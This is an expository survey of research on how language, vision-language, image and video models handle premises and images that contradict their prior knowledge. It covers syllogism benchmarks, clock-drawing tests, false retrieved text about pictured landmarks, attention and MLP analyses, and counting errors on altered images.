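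The average also covers large differences between datasets and models. Accuracy fell from 96% to 68% on a set of classical syllogisms, but only from 76% to 71% on CounterLogic's own items. On the syllogisms, Qwen 2.5 7B dropped from 87.9% to 28.0%, while o3-mini, a reasoning model, scored 89.7% in both conditions. For four of the six datasets, the researchers had to rely on the models' own judgements of which conclusions were believable. The 14-point average therefore combines rather different tests and is a poor guide to how a current reasoning model would do.

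Longer chains of reasoning did not widen the gap, although the researchers added only true steps. Logical form mattered more. The gap exceeded 30 points for disjunctive syllogism ("p or q; not p; therefore q") but was small for simpler forms without negation, such as "if p then q; p; therefore q".

Joishy and colleagues then tried a method they call Flag & Reason. The model first answers yes or no to whether the conclusion is factually correct. In a second turn of the same conversation, it judges whether the conclusion follows from the premises. This halved the average gap to 7 points and raised overall accuracy by 4 points. On the syllogisms, GPT-4o rose from 86.8% to 99.7%, but Llama 3.1 8B fell from 95.5% to 84.1%.

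The benefit disappeared when Joishy and colleagues put both questions into one prompt. They think the separate turn helps the model keep its stored knowledge apart from the task's premises. A simpler explanation may be that once a model has stated the fact, it no longer treats the second question as a request for that fact. Under either explanation, instructions alone were not enough, because the ordinary prompt already told the models to disregard whether the premises were true.

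Newer models still sometimes drift from a supposition in long answers. In *The Illusion of What If*, the August 2026 collection of open-ended questions, GPT-5.5 drifted from the premise in 14.5% of its answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 38.8%. These questions require a model to trace consequences through several connected mechanisms, so it has many more chances to go back to reasoning from real-world facts than it does in a syllogism.

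### Depicting something impossible

A video generator given a false premise has to depict it. *T2VPhysBench* (2025) tests ten video generators released between 2023 and 2025 on 12 physical laws, including Newton's laws, the conservation of energy and the law of reflection. The first set of prompts describes ordinary scenes that should obey a law, and a second set describes violations, such as an apple that accelerates through a vacuum with no force acting on it.

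Three people scored each video in the main test. A video received 0 if it failed to show the intended behaviour, 0.25 if it clearly violated the law, 0.5 if it was largely correct with minor inaccuracies, and 1 if it conformed fully. The final score is the average. The table gives the scores of five of the generators on both sets of prompts, with their ranks among the ten.

| Generator | Obeying the law | Rank | Breaking the law | Rank |
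|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.31 | 6 (tied) |
| Kling | 0.35 | 3 | 0.17 | 10 |
| Pika 2.2 | 0.32 | 5 | 0.48 | 1 |
| Hailuo | 0.22 | 9 | 0.46 | 2 (tied) |
| SD Video | 0.19 | 10 | 0.31 | 6 (tied) |

The ranking changes partly because the two tasks reward opposite behavior. A generator that makes liquids vanish by accident will score badly when mass should stay constant and well when the prompt describes a violation. A generator that has learned ordinary motion fairly well may still produce it when the prompt describes something else, which could explain the declines of Wan 2.1 and Kling. The group averages fit this account. When the prompts described violations, the mean score rose from 0.19 to 0.41 for conservation laws, which the generators handled worst in the ordinary test, but fell from 0.38 to 0.26 for laws with a characteristic visible effect, such as reflection and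 refraction.

*T2VPhysBench* attributes the reversals to memorised patterns rather than physical reasoning. That may be right, but the evidence is thin. In the second test, every generator's score on each group of laws is a multiple of one sixteenth before rounding. Averaging just four scores would produce this pattern, so one video could move a generator several places in the ranking. The scale also suits the second test poorly. "A clear violation" earns 0.25 in the first test and is the goal of the second, yet *T2VPhysBench* says the scores keep their meaning. It also counts compliance with the impossible prompts as a weakness, although a generator that breaks a law on request has done what the user wanted.

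### The clocks that show 10:10

Some prompts conflict with a model's strong expectations without contradicting any fact about the world. Image generators, for example, tend to draw clocks at 10:10, the time at which advertisers have photographed watches for decades. The likely cause is that many training images show this time, though none of the studies below tested that directly. Since 2:35 is a normal time for a clock to show, a prompt asking for it conflicts only with what the generator usually draws.

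Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, measured this habit with pictures of three identical clocks. When the prompt gave no time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the images from 52 generators. Cazzaniga then had the 20 current generators draw clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, using different versions of the request. One version gave the times in digits, another described the hands (for example, "the minute hand points exactly at the 7"), and a third added a simple drawing of the three dials to that description.

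Two AI models read the clocks without being given the requested times, a third read the clocks they disagreed on, and Cazzaniga settled the few cases still unresolved. An image counted as correct only if all three clocks were right, with a tolerance of five minutes for the minute hand.

| Request to the 20 current generators | All three clocks right | All three at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| No time given | not applicable | 69% |
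| Times in digits | 34% | 21% |
| Hands described in words | 30% | 18% |
| Description and drawn reference | 75% | 2% |

Two of the generators could not accept the drawing. For the other 18, the share of correct images rose from 38% with digits to 75% with the drawing. The careful description did no better than the digits.

The results varied widely between generators. GPT 2.5 Flare and GPT 2.5 Sunburst drew every requested time correctly in all conditions. Flux.2 Pro, Flux.2 Max and MAI Image 2.5 drew every clock at 10:10, whether the prompt gave no time, a time in digits or a description. The average of 34% therefore describes hardly any individual generator and understates what the best ones could do in October 2026.

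*Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) reports the same tendency across a wider range of requested times. Flux.2 drew 10:10 in 48% of 1,000 images, and Google's Nano Banana did so in 47% of 100. The paper's method gives the generator the clock's geometry explicitly instead of relying on words alone.

### Failing to understand and failing to carry out

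A model may give a wrong answer or picture because it never took in the supposition, or because it took it in but could not work out or draw the result. Written reasoning sometimes shows which. When Qwen-VL 7B answered the question about the dining table and the sofa, it correctly placed the table on the left and the sofa on the right. It then restated the supposition that the two had changed places but did not apply it, concluding that the table "would still be to the left". Similarly, GPT-5.5 kept to the premise in most of its answers in *The Illusion of What If*, yet about half of them had a gap in the chain of causes.

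Pictures occasionally contain the same kind of evidence. In a pilot for the clock study, six images showed the requested time as text, for example in a watch's date window, while the hands stayed at 10:10. The generator had evidently processed the time as a string of characters without converting it into angles. The results for MAI Image 2.5 support this interpretation. It got none of nine images right from digits or from words, and all nine right with the drawing. The drawing removes the need for conversion, but it also made some dials flatter and plainer, and Cazzaniga notes that plainer dials may be easier to draw or to read.

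How often a generator draws 10:10 by default is a poor guide to whether it can draw a stated time. With no time in the prompt, Seedream 5 Pro drew 24 of 27 clocks at 10:10, but it got all nine images right when the prompt gave the times in digits. Ideogram 4.5 drew only six of 27 at 10:10 and got none of the nine right. Across the 20 generators, 44% of the incorrect clocks drawn from times in digits showed 10:10, and the rest had other errors, such as swapped hour and minute hands. So a good part of the failure is an inability to set clock hands from text, which would remain even if the generators stopped defaulting to 10:10.

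In *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these abilities by writing 1,092 scenarios in three versions. The first follows the real laws of nature or society. The second changes a law and states how the result would look. The third makes the same change but leaves the generator to deduce the result. Two vision-language models, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL 235B, scored the images from 0 to 1.

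Gemini 3 Pro scored Nano Banana Pro, the best of 14 generators, at 0.93, 0.76 and 0.67 on the three versions, and FLUX.2-dev, an open model, at 0.83, 0.48 and 0.29. Both generators' scores fell more from the first version to the second than from the second to the third. Much of the difficulty therefore arises even when the prompt spells out the result.

Further tests on the ten open generators, with Qwen3-VL 235B as the only judge, help to explain the loss. In one, the generators had to draw unusual combinations of things, with no altered law. They scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.97 for common combinations, so they could draw most of the unusual ones. In another, the researchers replaced the names of objects or properties with descriptions, which should weaken the usual associations. Every generator's score rose, but by at most 0.09. Learned associations therefore interfere, but they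 probably do not account for most of the failure.

The remaining test used simple symbolic scenes to check whether the generators could follow a rule, such as gravity pulling left instead of down. They averaged 0.33 with altered rules and only 0.38 with real ones. Lei and colleagues take the low scores as a sign that following rules is the main bottleneck. On these numbers, most of that weakness is unrelated to whether the rule is true. The video results were similar, with the ten generators averaging 0.31 on prompts that described lawful scenes and 0.34 on prompts that described impossible ones. The impossible scenes alone would have made this look like a failure to depict different physics, but the generators could not reliably depict ordinary physics either.

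## Text that contradicts known facts about a pictured person, building or artwork

A passage that a search system adds to a prompt is presented as fact, unlike a supposition, and it may contradict what the model learned about the subject of the question. Paraselli and colleagues tested whether the model's answer depends on whether the question identifies that subject by name or by picture. Each prompt began with a few sentences about a subject, one of them false, such as a statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo. The prompt then gave either the subject's name or a picture of it, followed by a question about the false detail. The opening sentences always used the name, so the two versions differed only in how the question identified its subject.

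The 37,970 pairs of subject and false statement cover celebrities (2,856 pairs about occupation, birth year or nationality), buildings (16,230 about country, completion year or architect) and artworks (18,884 about the artist or the country where the work is now). Only about 3% to 7% of the pairs passed both the recognition and recall checks for a given model. Most of the others failed the recognition check. Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, recognised the building in 256 of the 5,410 pairs about a building's country, and 224 of those passed the recall check. The results therefore concern famous subjects and facts that the models can recall.

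The models were told to use both the supplied text and their own knowledge, but not which to trust. A prior answer is therefore not necessarily a mistake, and would be desirable if, for example, a scan came with misleading clinical notes. It is unclear why replacing a name with a photograph should change the answer. The table gives the share of prior answers first when the question named the subject, then when it showed a picture.

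| Model | Building's country | Artist | Person's occupation | Person's birth year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.2% → 83.0% | 5.6% → 37.4% | 9.7% → 24.6% | 2.9% → 2.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3.6% → 2.9% | 13.1% → 6.7% | 11.6% → 13.2% | 1.5% → 1.5% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 88.8% → 98.9% | 25.9% → 74.5% | 48.9% → 77.2% | 0% → 0% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 91.1% → 98.3% | 37.4% → 84.7% | 59.8% → 74.5% | 7.0% → 4.0% |
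| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.8% → 34.8% | 4.0% → 52.2% | 25.6% → 60.7% | 2.1% → 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 80.9% → 83.4% | 24.2% → 63.6% | 43.0% → 59.9% | 1.3% → 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 35.2% → 55.5% | 14.5% → 24.5% | 14.4% → 21.6% | 2.9% → 2.9% |

Gemma-3-12B had the largest gap. It almost never gave a building's true country when the question named the building, but usually did when the question showed a picture of it instead. Gemma-3-27B had almost no gap, and for artists it followed the false text slightly more often with pictures. Size alone can't explain Gemma-3-27B's result, because the largest Qwen and Ministral models still had gaps.

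Some gaps are small only because the model gave the true answer despite the text in both versions. Ministral-3-8B gave the true country in 89% of 178 cases even with a name, which left little room for an increase. The number of cases in which it did not give the true country fell from 20 to 2. Other cells have too few cases to support firm conclusions. The same model's prior answers about architects rose from 30% to 60%, but that is a change of three answers out of ten.

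When asked for a birth year, all the models nearly always took it from the text, whether the person was named or pictured. For building completion dates, however, Qwen2.5-VL-32B answered from prior knowledge 12.9% of the time when the building was named and 32.6% when it was pictured.

### How the false text loses its effect

In each layer of a language model, attention moves information between tokens, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the values at each token separately. Research on text-only models suggests that when a prompt names the Eiffel Tower, MLPs in the early layers add stored facts about it, such as its country, to the values at the name's tokens. Attention in later layers then carries the relevant fact to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

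This process often works less well with pictures. *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (2024) compared how well models answer factual questions about subjects shown in images and subjects named in text, and attributed the difference to how late the information leaves the image tokens. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 multimodal models, using only subjects that each model could identify, and found that 11 recalled facts less well from pictures than from names. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an early open model, answered 19% of questions correctly, while the text-only model inside it answered 30% correctly.

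Venhoff and colleagues traced the loss in the LLaVA models to late recognition. These models recognize what a picture shows only in the middle layers, after the early MLPs that would have supplied the facts. The researchers took questions that the text-only model had answered correctly and the multimodal model had not, then copied the text-only model's early MLP outputs into the multimodal model. This corrected 35% of the answers, compared with 16% when they chose the positions at random.

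Paraselli and colleagues argue that models ignore false text about a pictured subject because they are slow to recognize the picture. In their account, when the subject is named instead, the name's tokens attend to the false text in the early layers. The MLPs then add less information about the country the model has stored for that subject, so the model answers from the text. A picture takes more layers to become something the model can connect with the name in the text. By then, the MLPs have already added the stored country at the image tokens, so the model answers with that country.

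They tested this on the smallest model from each of the three families, using the questions about countries, artists and occupations, where the gaps were largest. They first disabled the MLPs at the subject's tokens, five consecutive layers at a time, and measured the log-probability margin between the prior and context answers. The margin moved strongly towards the context answer when the subject was pictured, and much less when it was named. The largest shifts came from disabling the early layers in Gemma and Qwen, and layers 9 to 14 or so in Ministral. These MLPs evidently supply much of the prior answer when the subject appears in a picture.

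The weaker effect with names could mean that the MLPs always contribute less for names, or that attention to the false text suppresses them. To distinguish between these explanations, the second experiment stopped the subject's tokens from attending to the text, from the first layer up to a chosen one. The margin then moved strongly towards the prior answer with names, as expected if attention suppresses the MLPs, but only slightly with pictures.

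Blocking attention could also have worked by keeping the false country from reaching the subject's tokens directly. The researchers tested this by repeating the experiment with the MLP outputs restored to their values from a normal run. Most of the shift with names disappeared, so attention to the text acts mainly by changing the MLP outputs.

The third experiment, called back-patching, started the model with a picture it had already partly processed. The researchers ran the model without the false text, took the values at the image tokens from a later layer, and inserted them into the first layer of a run that included the text. Prior answers fell to near the rate for names in all three models. The result for Ministral is less clear because the drop required values from the later layers, where unrelated answers also became more common.

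Gemma-3-27B has no gap, so if the account is right, it should suppress stored facts in both versions. It did, since blocking attention to the text moved its answers towards the prior with both names and pictures. The experiments do not show why this model can do this when the smaller Gemma cannot.

Clues in some photographs, such as a basketball player's jersey, could have revealed the answer, but they can't explain much of the result. The patterns were broadly the same for a building's country and an artwork's artist, which are harder to infer from a picture.

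### Slow recognition or a poor match

Late recognition fits the LLaVA models better than it fits Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, two of the three models in these experiments. Venhoff and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify the pictured object from the values at each layer. The classifiers did poorly until the middle layers in the LLaVA models, but did well from the start in Gemma and Qwen. Their pictures showed general kinds of object, and a particular building may take longer to recognise. Even so, the stored facts that are not suppressed in these two models come from early MLPs, so the models must recognise the building early enough to look up its country. They may still match the picture poorly to the written name.

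In another experiment that supports this conclusion, Paraselli and colleagues replaced the subject's name in the false text with a photograph, so that it read "The entity pictured is located in Tokyo." All three models then gave more prior answers to questions that named the subject, but questions that showed it in the same photograph as the text drew fewer, at a rate close to the original rate for named subjects. A model presumably needs as many layers to recognise the second copy of the photograph as the first, but it can match identical copies without recognising either. The reduction was smaller when the question used a different photograph of the same subject, which also suggests that matching matters more than how quickly the model recognises the subject.

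One way to try to create that match is to ask the model to write down the name first. Paraselli and colleagues asked each model to identify the subject, compare the text with its own knowledge in a few sentences and then answer. The prompt included two worked examples, one that followed the text and one that did not. The gap between pictures and names barely changed for Qwen2.5-VL-7B (24 to 27 points) or Ministral-3-8B (30 to 31 points), although Ministral's rate of prior answers fell by about 29 points with both pictures and names. Gemma-3-12B's gap narrowed from 27 to 16 points, almost entirely because it gave more prior answers to questions with names.

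The same kind of prompt had helped with simple recall in Venhoff and colleagues' test, where it raised GPT-4o's accuracy with pictures from 73% to 79%, equal to its accuracy with names. Writing the name gives a model another way to reach its stored facts, which helps when it has trouble recalling them. But it doesn't remove the facts that the MLPs have already added at the image tokens, which may be why it helped so little with the conflict.

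### Which false statements models accept

Jia, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models*, conclude that multimodal models rely more on their own knowledge than on supplied evidence. Their test, MMKC-Bench, has 1,593 items with 2,701 images and uses three kinds of false text. The text may misidentify the subject (calling the Sydney Opera House the Eiffel Tower), get a fact about the subject wrong (such as Elon Musk's birth year), or misinterpret a gesture, action, emotion or symbol (describing an "OK" sign as a sign of rejection).

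The table shows the shares of prior and context answers, in that order, after one false text. The first three columns cover answers the models wrote themselves.

| Model | Misidentified subject | False fact | Misinterpreted gesture or symbol | False fact, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66%, 20% | 26%, 62% | 13%, 48% | 50%, 48% |
| InternVL3-8B | 60%, 19% | 27%, 53% | 27%, 15% | 46%, 45% |
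| GPT-4o mini | 76%, 2% | 36%, 47% | 45%, 5% | 54%, 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68%, 21% | 46%, 35% | 32%, 48% | 56%, 41% |

The conclusion holds best for misidentified subjects. When the text got a fact wrong and the models wrote their own answers, three of the four gave the context answer more often than the prior answer. In multiple choice, the rates of the two answers were fairly close. This difference between misidentified subjects and wrong facts is reasonable, because anyone who recognises the Sydney Opera House can see that the text names the wrong building, but a photograph of Musk does not show when he was born.

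Whether a model keeps its prior answer also depends on the kind of fact. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept its prior answer for 93% of occupations, 26% of nationalities and 4% of birth years. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro were 89%, 29% and 32%. For brands, the models usually accepted a false founding year but rejected a false main product. Paraselli and colleagues also found that models resist false text about occupations but not about birth years, though they built their celebrity questions partly from MMKC-Bench, so the agreement is not fully independent.

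Jia and colleagues suggest that models neglect the evidence because their training consists mostly of single images with captions, which gives them little practice at combining sources. MMKC-Bench can't test the effect of the picture, because it has no version in which the question names the subject instead of showing it. Jia and colleagues also report that larger Qwen2.5-VL models gave more prior answers. Paraselli and colleagues found a less regular pattern. For pictured buildings, the rate of prior answers was 35% at 7 billion parameters, 83% at 32 billion and 56% at 72 billion.

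A model might keep its prior answer because it detected the contradiction and rejected the text, or because it missed the contradiction. When Jia and colleagues asked directly whether a conflict existed, the four models averaged 75% to 79% accuracy. However, Qwen2.5-VL-7B detected only 51% of the false facts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 69%. Some prior answers may therefore not result from rejecting the text.

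### The same passage as text and as a picture

In the tests so far, the picture mainly identifies the subject. A picture can also contain the false statement itself, as a scanned page might. Lee and colleagues studied this case with written questions, so the model had to read the text in the picture but did not have to recognise anyone.

On swapped passages, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the passage's answer more often on questions with a picture than on questions with text, while GPT-4o did the reverse. On ConflictQA, where language models wrote the contradicting passages from scratch, all three gave the passage's answer more often with a picture, by 32 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 11 for GPT-5.4 and 12 for GPT-4o. The published figures imply that Claude gave the passage's answer in all three tries on about 21% of questions with text and 53% with a picture. Differences were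 mostly small among the open models, except for the two LLaVA models, which gave the passage's answer more often with text.

The kind of picture may explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Paraselli and colleagues, who found that including a photograph in the false text made models follow the text less when the question named the subject. A model can read the subject's name in a picture of a passage and match it with the name in the question, but with a photograph, which includes no name, it has to recognise the subject first.

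Lee and colleagues also supplied a text and a picture that supported different false answers. Many models tended to follow whichever came second. Reversing the order changed whether the model preferred the text or the picture for 8 of the 13 models on ConflictQA and for 6 on the swapped passages. InternVL3-8B changed its preference on 67% of the ConflictQA pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 4%. Order had a much weaker effect when both passages were texts or both were pictures, so a general preference for the latest source does not fully explain the pattern.

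Part of the difference between models comes from how they prepare an image. When Lee and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL images divided and resized in LLaVA's way, it switched from favoring the picture to favoring the text, by nearly as much as LLaVA does. Preparing LLaVA's images in Qwen's way changed little. LLaVA's method may make small print harder to read, so some of the apparent preference for text may be due to poor legibility.

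### Attempts at a remedy

Instructions did little to correct these imbalances. When Lee and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to consider the text and the picture jointly, its preference for the picture rose from 2 to 71 on their scale of −100 to 100 when the picture came first. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on examples of misleading pictures worked somewhat better. When given a single picture of a passage, the fine-tuned model followed 83% of misleading passages, down from 93%, and 84% of reliable ones, up from 80%. The improvement is modest, but it reflects more than a lower reliance on pictures, which would have reduced the share of reliable passages followed too.

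*Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Large Vision Language Models via Knowledge Conflict Mitigation* (An, Nie and colleagues, 2026) instead intervenes inside the model, disabling neurons that hold stored knowledge and strengthening the influence of the supplied text. This suits a system whose sources are more reliable than the model's memory, but it would presumably also make the model more likely to accept false text.

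*CC-VQA* (Hong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that tries to decide which source is right when a model answers questions about photographs using retrieved encyclopedia sections. The method requires no further training. The model first writes out its own knowledge as a passage to compare with the retrieved text. For each passage, it then describes which visible features of the photograph bear on the passage's answer. Finally, it summarises where the passages disagree and which features could settle the disagreement, such as the stem of a mushroom when two passages name different species.

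Two further steps deal with irrelevant text. The retrieved passages in their sample averaged 107 sentences, and for 90% of questions the answer was among the quarter of sentences most similar to the question and image. Models keep track of word order by giving each token a position number, which normally rises by 1. Hong and colleagues let it rise by only 0.5 in the less relevant sentences, which shortens the space those sentences occupy. When the model generates its answer, they also adjust how it combines its predictions with and without the retrieved text, using a score for the degree of conflict:

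conflict score = σ(D + ΔH + K + δ)

Here D measures how much the two sets of predictions differ, and ΔH is the difference in their uncertainty. K is larger when the retrieved sentences are less relevant or when relevance is spread thinly across them. δ is a small constant, and σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1.

With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the method was more accurate than ordinary retrieval on two sets of questions that require encyclopedic knowledge about a photograph. Accuracy rose from 31.2% to 36.1% on Encyclopedic VQA and from 41.8% to 45.1% on InfoSeek. On 10,000 InfoSeek questions, comparing the passages added 1.9 points, adjusting the predictions added 0.8 and compressing the less relevant sentences added 0.9.

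The researchers also found that ordinary retrieval corrected 16.8% of answers and turned 10.5% from right to wrong, while CC-VQA corrected 18.6% and turned 7.7% wrong. If these are shares of all questions, ordinary retrieval gained only about 6 points, well below the 18 points reported for InfoSeek as a whole. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing the two methods than for measuring the benefit of retrieval.

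CC-VQA also seems to help the model find answers in long passages, so some of the improvement may not come from resolving conflicts. When Hong and colleagues made sure that the correct section was among those supplied, accuracy rose from 55.3% with ordinary retrieval to 66.5% with CC-VQA, a much larger gain than without that guarantee.

Comparing visible features works best when retrieval has found an article about the wrong subject. For example, a mushroom's stem can show which of two articles describes the species in the photograph. But if the article is about the right building and gives the wrong architect, the photograph usually won't show the error.

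## Images that contradict what is normally true

A picture can supply a premise without any words, as a photograph of a puma with five legs does. As with the three-legged peacock, a model may count the legs or recall the usual number, and an ordinary photograph cannot show which. Wang and colleagues treat such methods as alternatives, each with its own probability, so the chance of any answer is a sum over the methods. With only two methods, the effect on accuracy is easy to work out. Suppose a model recalls on a share r of questions and counts on the rest, that recall always gives the usual number, and that counting succeeds with probability c. Then

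accuracy on ordinary images = r + (1 − r)c

accuracy on altered images = (1 − r)c

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves exactly r, so the conflict gap between matched images estimates how often a model recalls, provided that the items are as easy to count in the altered images as in the ordinary ones.

### How often models recall

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) changed one element of familiar things, such as adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They tested five leading models of early 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five models answered every question about 66 unaltered images correctly. On altered images, their accuracy averaged 17.05% across seven tasks, and 75.70% of all their answers were the ones that would be correct for the normal version.

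In two of the seven tasks behind that average, some or all of the images do not contradict world knowledge. One task uses optical illusions, and half of its images are the unaltered originals. The models scored 78.0% on these and 23.7% on the altered versions. The other uses invented grids in which one cell breaks the pattern of its neighbours, so the misleading expectation comes from the picture rather than from world knowledge. On the remaining five tasks, the models averaged 9.2%, and about 96% of their errors were the answer that prior knowledge would suggest. The table covers these five tasks and adds results for GPT-5, which the researchers tested later.

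| Alteration | Correct, five models | Prior answer, five models | Correct, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One extra leg on an animal | 2.1% | 94.1% | 4.8% |
| Changed car or shoe logo | 6.1% | 93.0% | 15.0% |
| One star or stripe more or fewer on a flag | 9.3% | 88.9% | 25.8% |
| One piece missing or swapped on a chess or xiangqi board | 26.3% | 67.9% | 84.7% |
| One row or column more or fewer on a game board | 2.3% | 93.5% | 18.2% |

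GPT-5 scored far higher than the earlier models on chess pieces, where the best of them had scored 44%, but it still answered fewer than 5% of the questions about legs correctly. It averaged 30.7% across all seven tasks, and Grok-4 averaged 17.7%. The game board scores are doubtful because, for both models, they match the scores for the invented grids to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

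Some of these items are also hard to count. A model could miscount the 19 lines on a Go board for reasons unrelated to priors. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) therefore kept most counts small. Its 554 pairs of images include a car with six wheels and a parrot with four legs, each matched with an ordinary version that differs only in the counted part. The models chose from four numbers, including the usual count.

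Sixteen models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones. They gave the usual number in 39.1% of their answers to the altered images, which accounted for 77% of their errors there. Other errors rose only from 8.4% to 11.4% of answers, so nearly all of the lost accuracy came from models giving the usual number. The majority vote of 25 people per image was correct on 97.5% of the altered images, but this measure hides individual mistakes.

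A high score on ordinary images did not reliably predict a high score on altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best score on ordinary images, 96.9%, but got 47.5% of the altered images right, behind the open models Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%). Accuracy also varied by subject. Models were right about 82% of the altered houses but only 20% of the altered bugs. The altered houses probably conflict less with world knowledge, since a cottage with three chimneys is unusual but possible.

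These models are fairly recent, but the main results come from runs with reasoning turned off. When Alzahrani and colleagues turned reasoning on for four open models, accuracy on the altered images rose by 3.8 points. None of the studies here included the strongest models of late 2026, so a score near 50% may not be the limit for current models.

### Finding the parts

A model is unlikely to lose count when there are only a few parts, but it may still fail to find them. To study this failure separately, Alzahrani and colleagues outlined the object in each altered image and drew a box around the counted parts. These marks also identify which visual tokens contain the evidence.

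They first blurred everything except the marked parts, which raised accuracy by 4.3 points. They attribute the gain to weaker recognition of the subject, but the blurring also marks which part of the image matters. Either way, the gain is about a tenth of the 42-point gap.

Next, they measured how much attention the marked tokens received from the position where the model produces its answer. Attention per token was 35.2% higher when Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly than when it answered wrongly, and 19.6% higher for Gemma-3-4B. To find out whether extra attention would correct the errors, they raised the marked tokens' scores in some of the attention heads, the units that compute attention in parallel within a layer:

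new score = old score + log α

Softmax exponentiates these scores, so setting α to 2 or 3 doubles or triples a marked token's weight relative to an unmarked one. Some settings also kept those heads from attending to the rest of the picture. The 14 open models gained 3.3 points on average, even though the researchers reported the best of 12 settings for each model. Too little attention to the parts is evidently one cause of the errors, but these results give little reason to think it is the main one.

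Some models can locate the parts they are asked to count. Moondream, which has only 2 billion parameters, has a counting mode that returns a coordinate for each object it locates. In Vo and colleagues' test, it counted the legs correctly in 74% of the altered animal images, compared with 5% for GPT-5. Vo and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could usually detect the fifth leg from the internal values of a small model that failed to report it.

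Giving a general-purpose model a closer view has had mixed results. When o4-mini had tools for cropping and zooming, it used them on only 30% of questions, and its accuracy rose from 23.2% to 25.1%. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) supplied the crops, zoomed views and boxes themselves, so the models didn't have to choose whether to use tools. Crops and zoomed views helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but several open models did no better or got worse. Removing the background had a larger effect in Vo and colleagues' test, raising average accuracy from 17.1% to 38.1%. This edit leaves the model less to search but also makes the subject harder to recognise, so the test can't show which matters more.

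### Scenes with the roles reversed

Besides unusual counts, images can show participants in swapped roles. *Seeing vs. Believing* (Ling, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with CAIT, a set built from 400 generated scenes, such as a rabbit chasing a tiger or a bear cub bottle-feeding a zookeeper. The model chooses between a sentence that describes the picture and one that puts the roles in their normal order. Both sentences mention the same participants, so recognising them does not help the model choose.

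| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People (five annotators) | 94.8% |
| Grok-4.3 | 89.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.5% |
| Open models with a reasoning mode (six) | 54.5% to 68.3% |
| Open models answering directly (eight) | 32.8% to 47.5% |

The abstract gives the best proprietary score as 88%, but Grok-4.3 has now passed that and is within six points of the human score. The abstract also puts the ordinary open models "at the chance level", but all eight scored below chance, which is 50% with two options. A model that could not tell who was chasing whom would score about 50%, while one that scored 33% chose the normal sentence about twice as often as the true one.

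Some of these models were better at describing the scene than at answering the question. Ling and colleagues asked each model to describe the picture, then had a stronger model choose between the two sentences from the description alone. Qwen3-VL 8B chose correctly 38.0% of the time, but the stronger model chose correctly 76.2% of the time using Qwen's descriptions. Qwen had evidently detected many of the reversals that it answered wrongly. Perhaps just having the normal sentence as an option led it to choose against what the picture showed.

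In CAIT, unlike in the paired sets, the odd sentence is always correct, so a model that always chose the odd sentence would get a perfect score. Because CAIT has no matching scenes in which the tiger chases the rabbit, its high scores are somewhat less informative than its low ones.

### Is the prior answer really a mistake?

All of these tests count the answer that is normally true as an error, though giving it can be reasonable. Five-legged pumas are far rarer than badly generated pictures of pumas, so a model that detects a fifth leg might reasonably treat it as an artefact. "How many legs does this animal have?" can also be a question about pumas in general. The prompts in Sun and colleagues' test make that reading more likely because they mention the normal case before asking about the picture. This makes GPT-5's fall from 78.3% on their original images to 46.7% on the altered ones hard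 to interpret.

Clear instructions raised accuracy only slightly, which suggests that most errors did not come from models detecting the extra part and then disregarding it. When Vo and colleagues told models not to assume anything from prior knowledge and to answer only from what was visible, average accuracy rose by 1.9 points, to 18.9%. To address the worry about artefacts, Alzahrani and colleagues warned that some images were digitally altered and that counts might be unrealistic. Accuracy rose by 4.3 points, to 53.8%. People scored about the same with or without the warning, so they had already taken the question to be about the picture.

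Rewording the question also did little. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" left the results almost unchanged, so the name in the question did not prompt the recall. Asking models to "count the legs" instead of asking "how many legs" raised the average of Vo and colleagues' five models only from 16.5% to 17.7%. It helped two Molmo models much more, from 29.5% to 45.3%, apparently because "count" made them more likely to use their trained ability to point at objects.

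Vo and colleagues also tested a stronger hint. They gave two models labelled examples of a normal and a five-legged animal, then added that the animal in the question had an unusual number of legs. With the hint, the share of o4-mini's answers that gave the normal number of legs fell from 77.9% to 13.0%, but its accuracy rose only from 2.6% to 8.3%. This is hard to explain if the model had been detecting the extra leg and leaving it out of its answer. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23.8% to 60.8%, but about three quarters of the test animals had five legs, so copying "five" from the example every time would have scored higher. Wang and colleagues use more balanced examples and report large gains.

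The artefact explanation also fits some images better than others. Vo and colleagues drew the flags, chess positions and game boards with code, so these pictures contain no traces of an image generator. A question about how many knights are on a board is also clearly about the board shown, rather than chess in general. The five earlier models still gave the answer that would normally be true to 68% of the questions about pieces and 93% of those about rows and columns.

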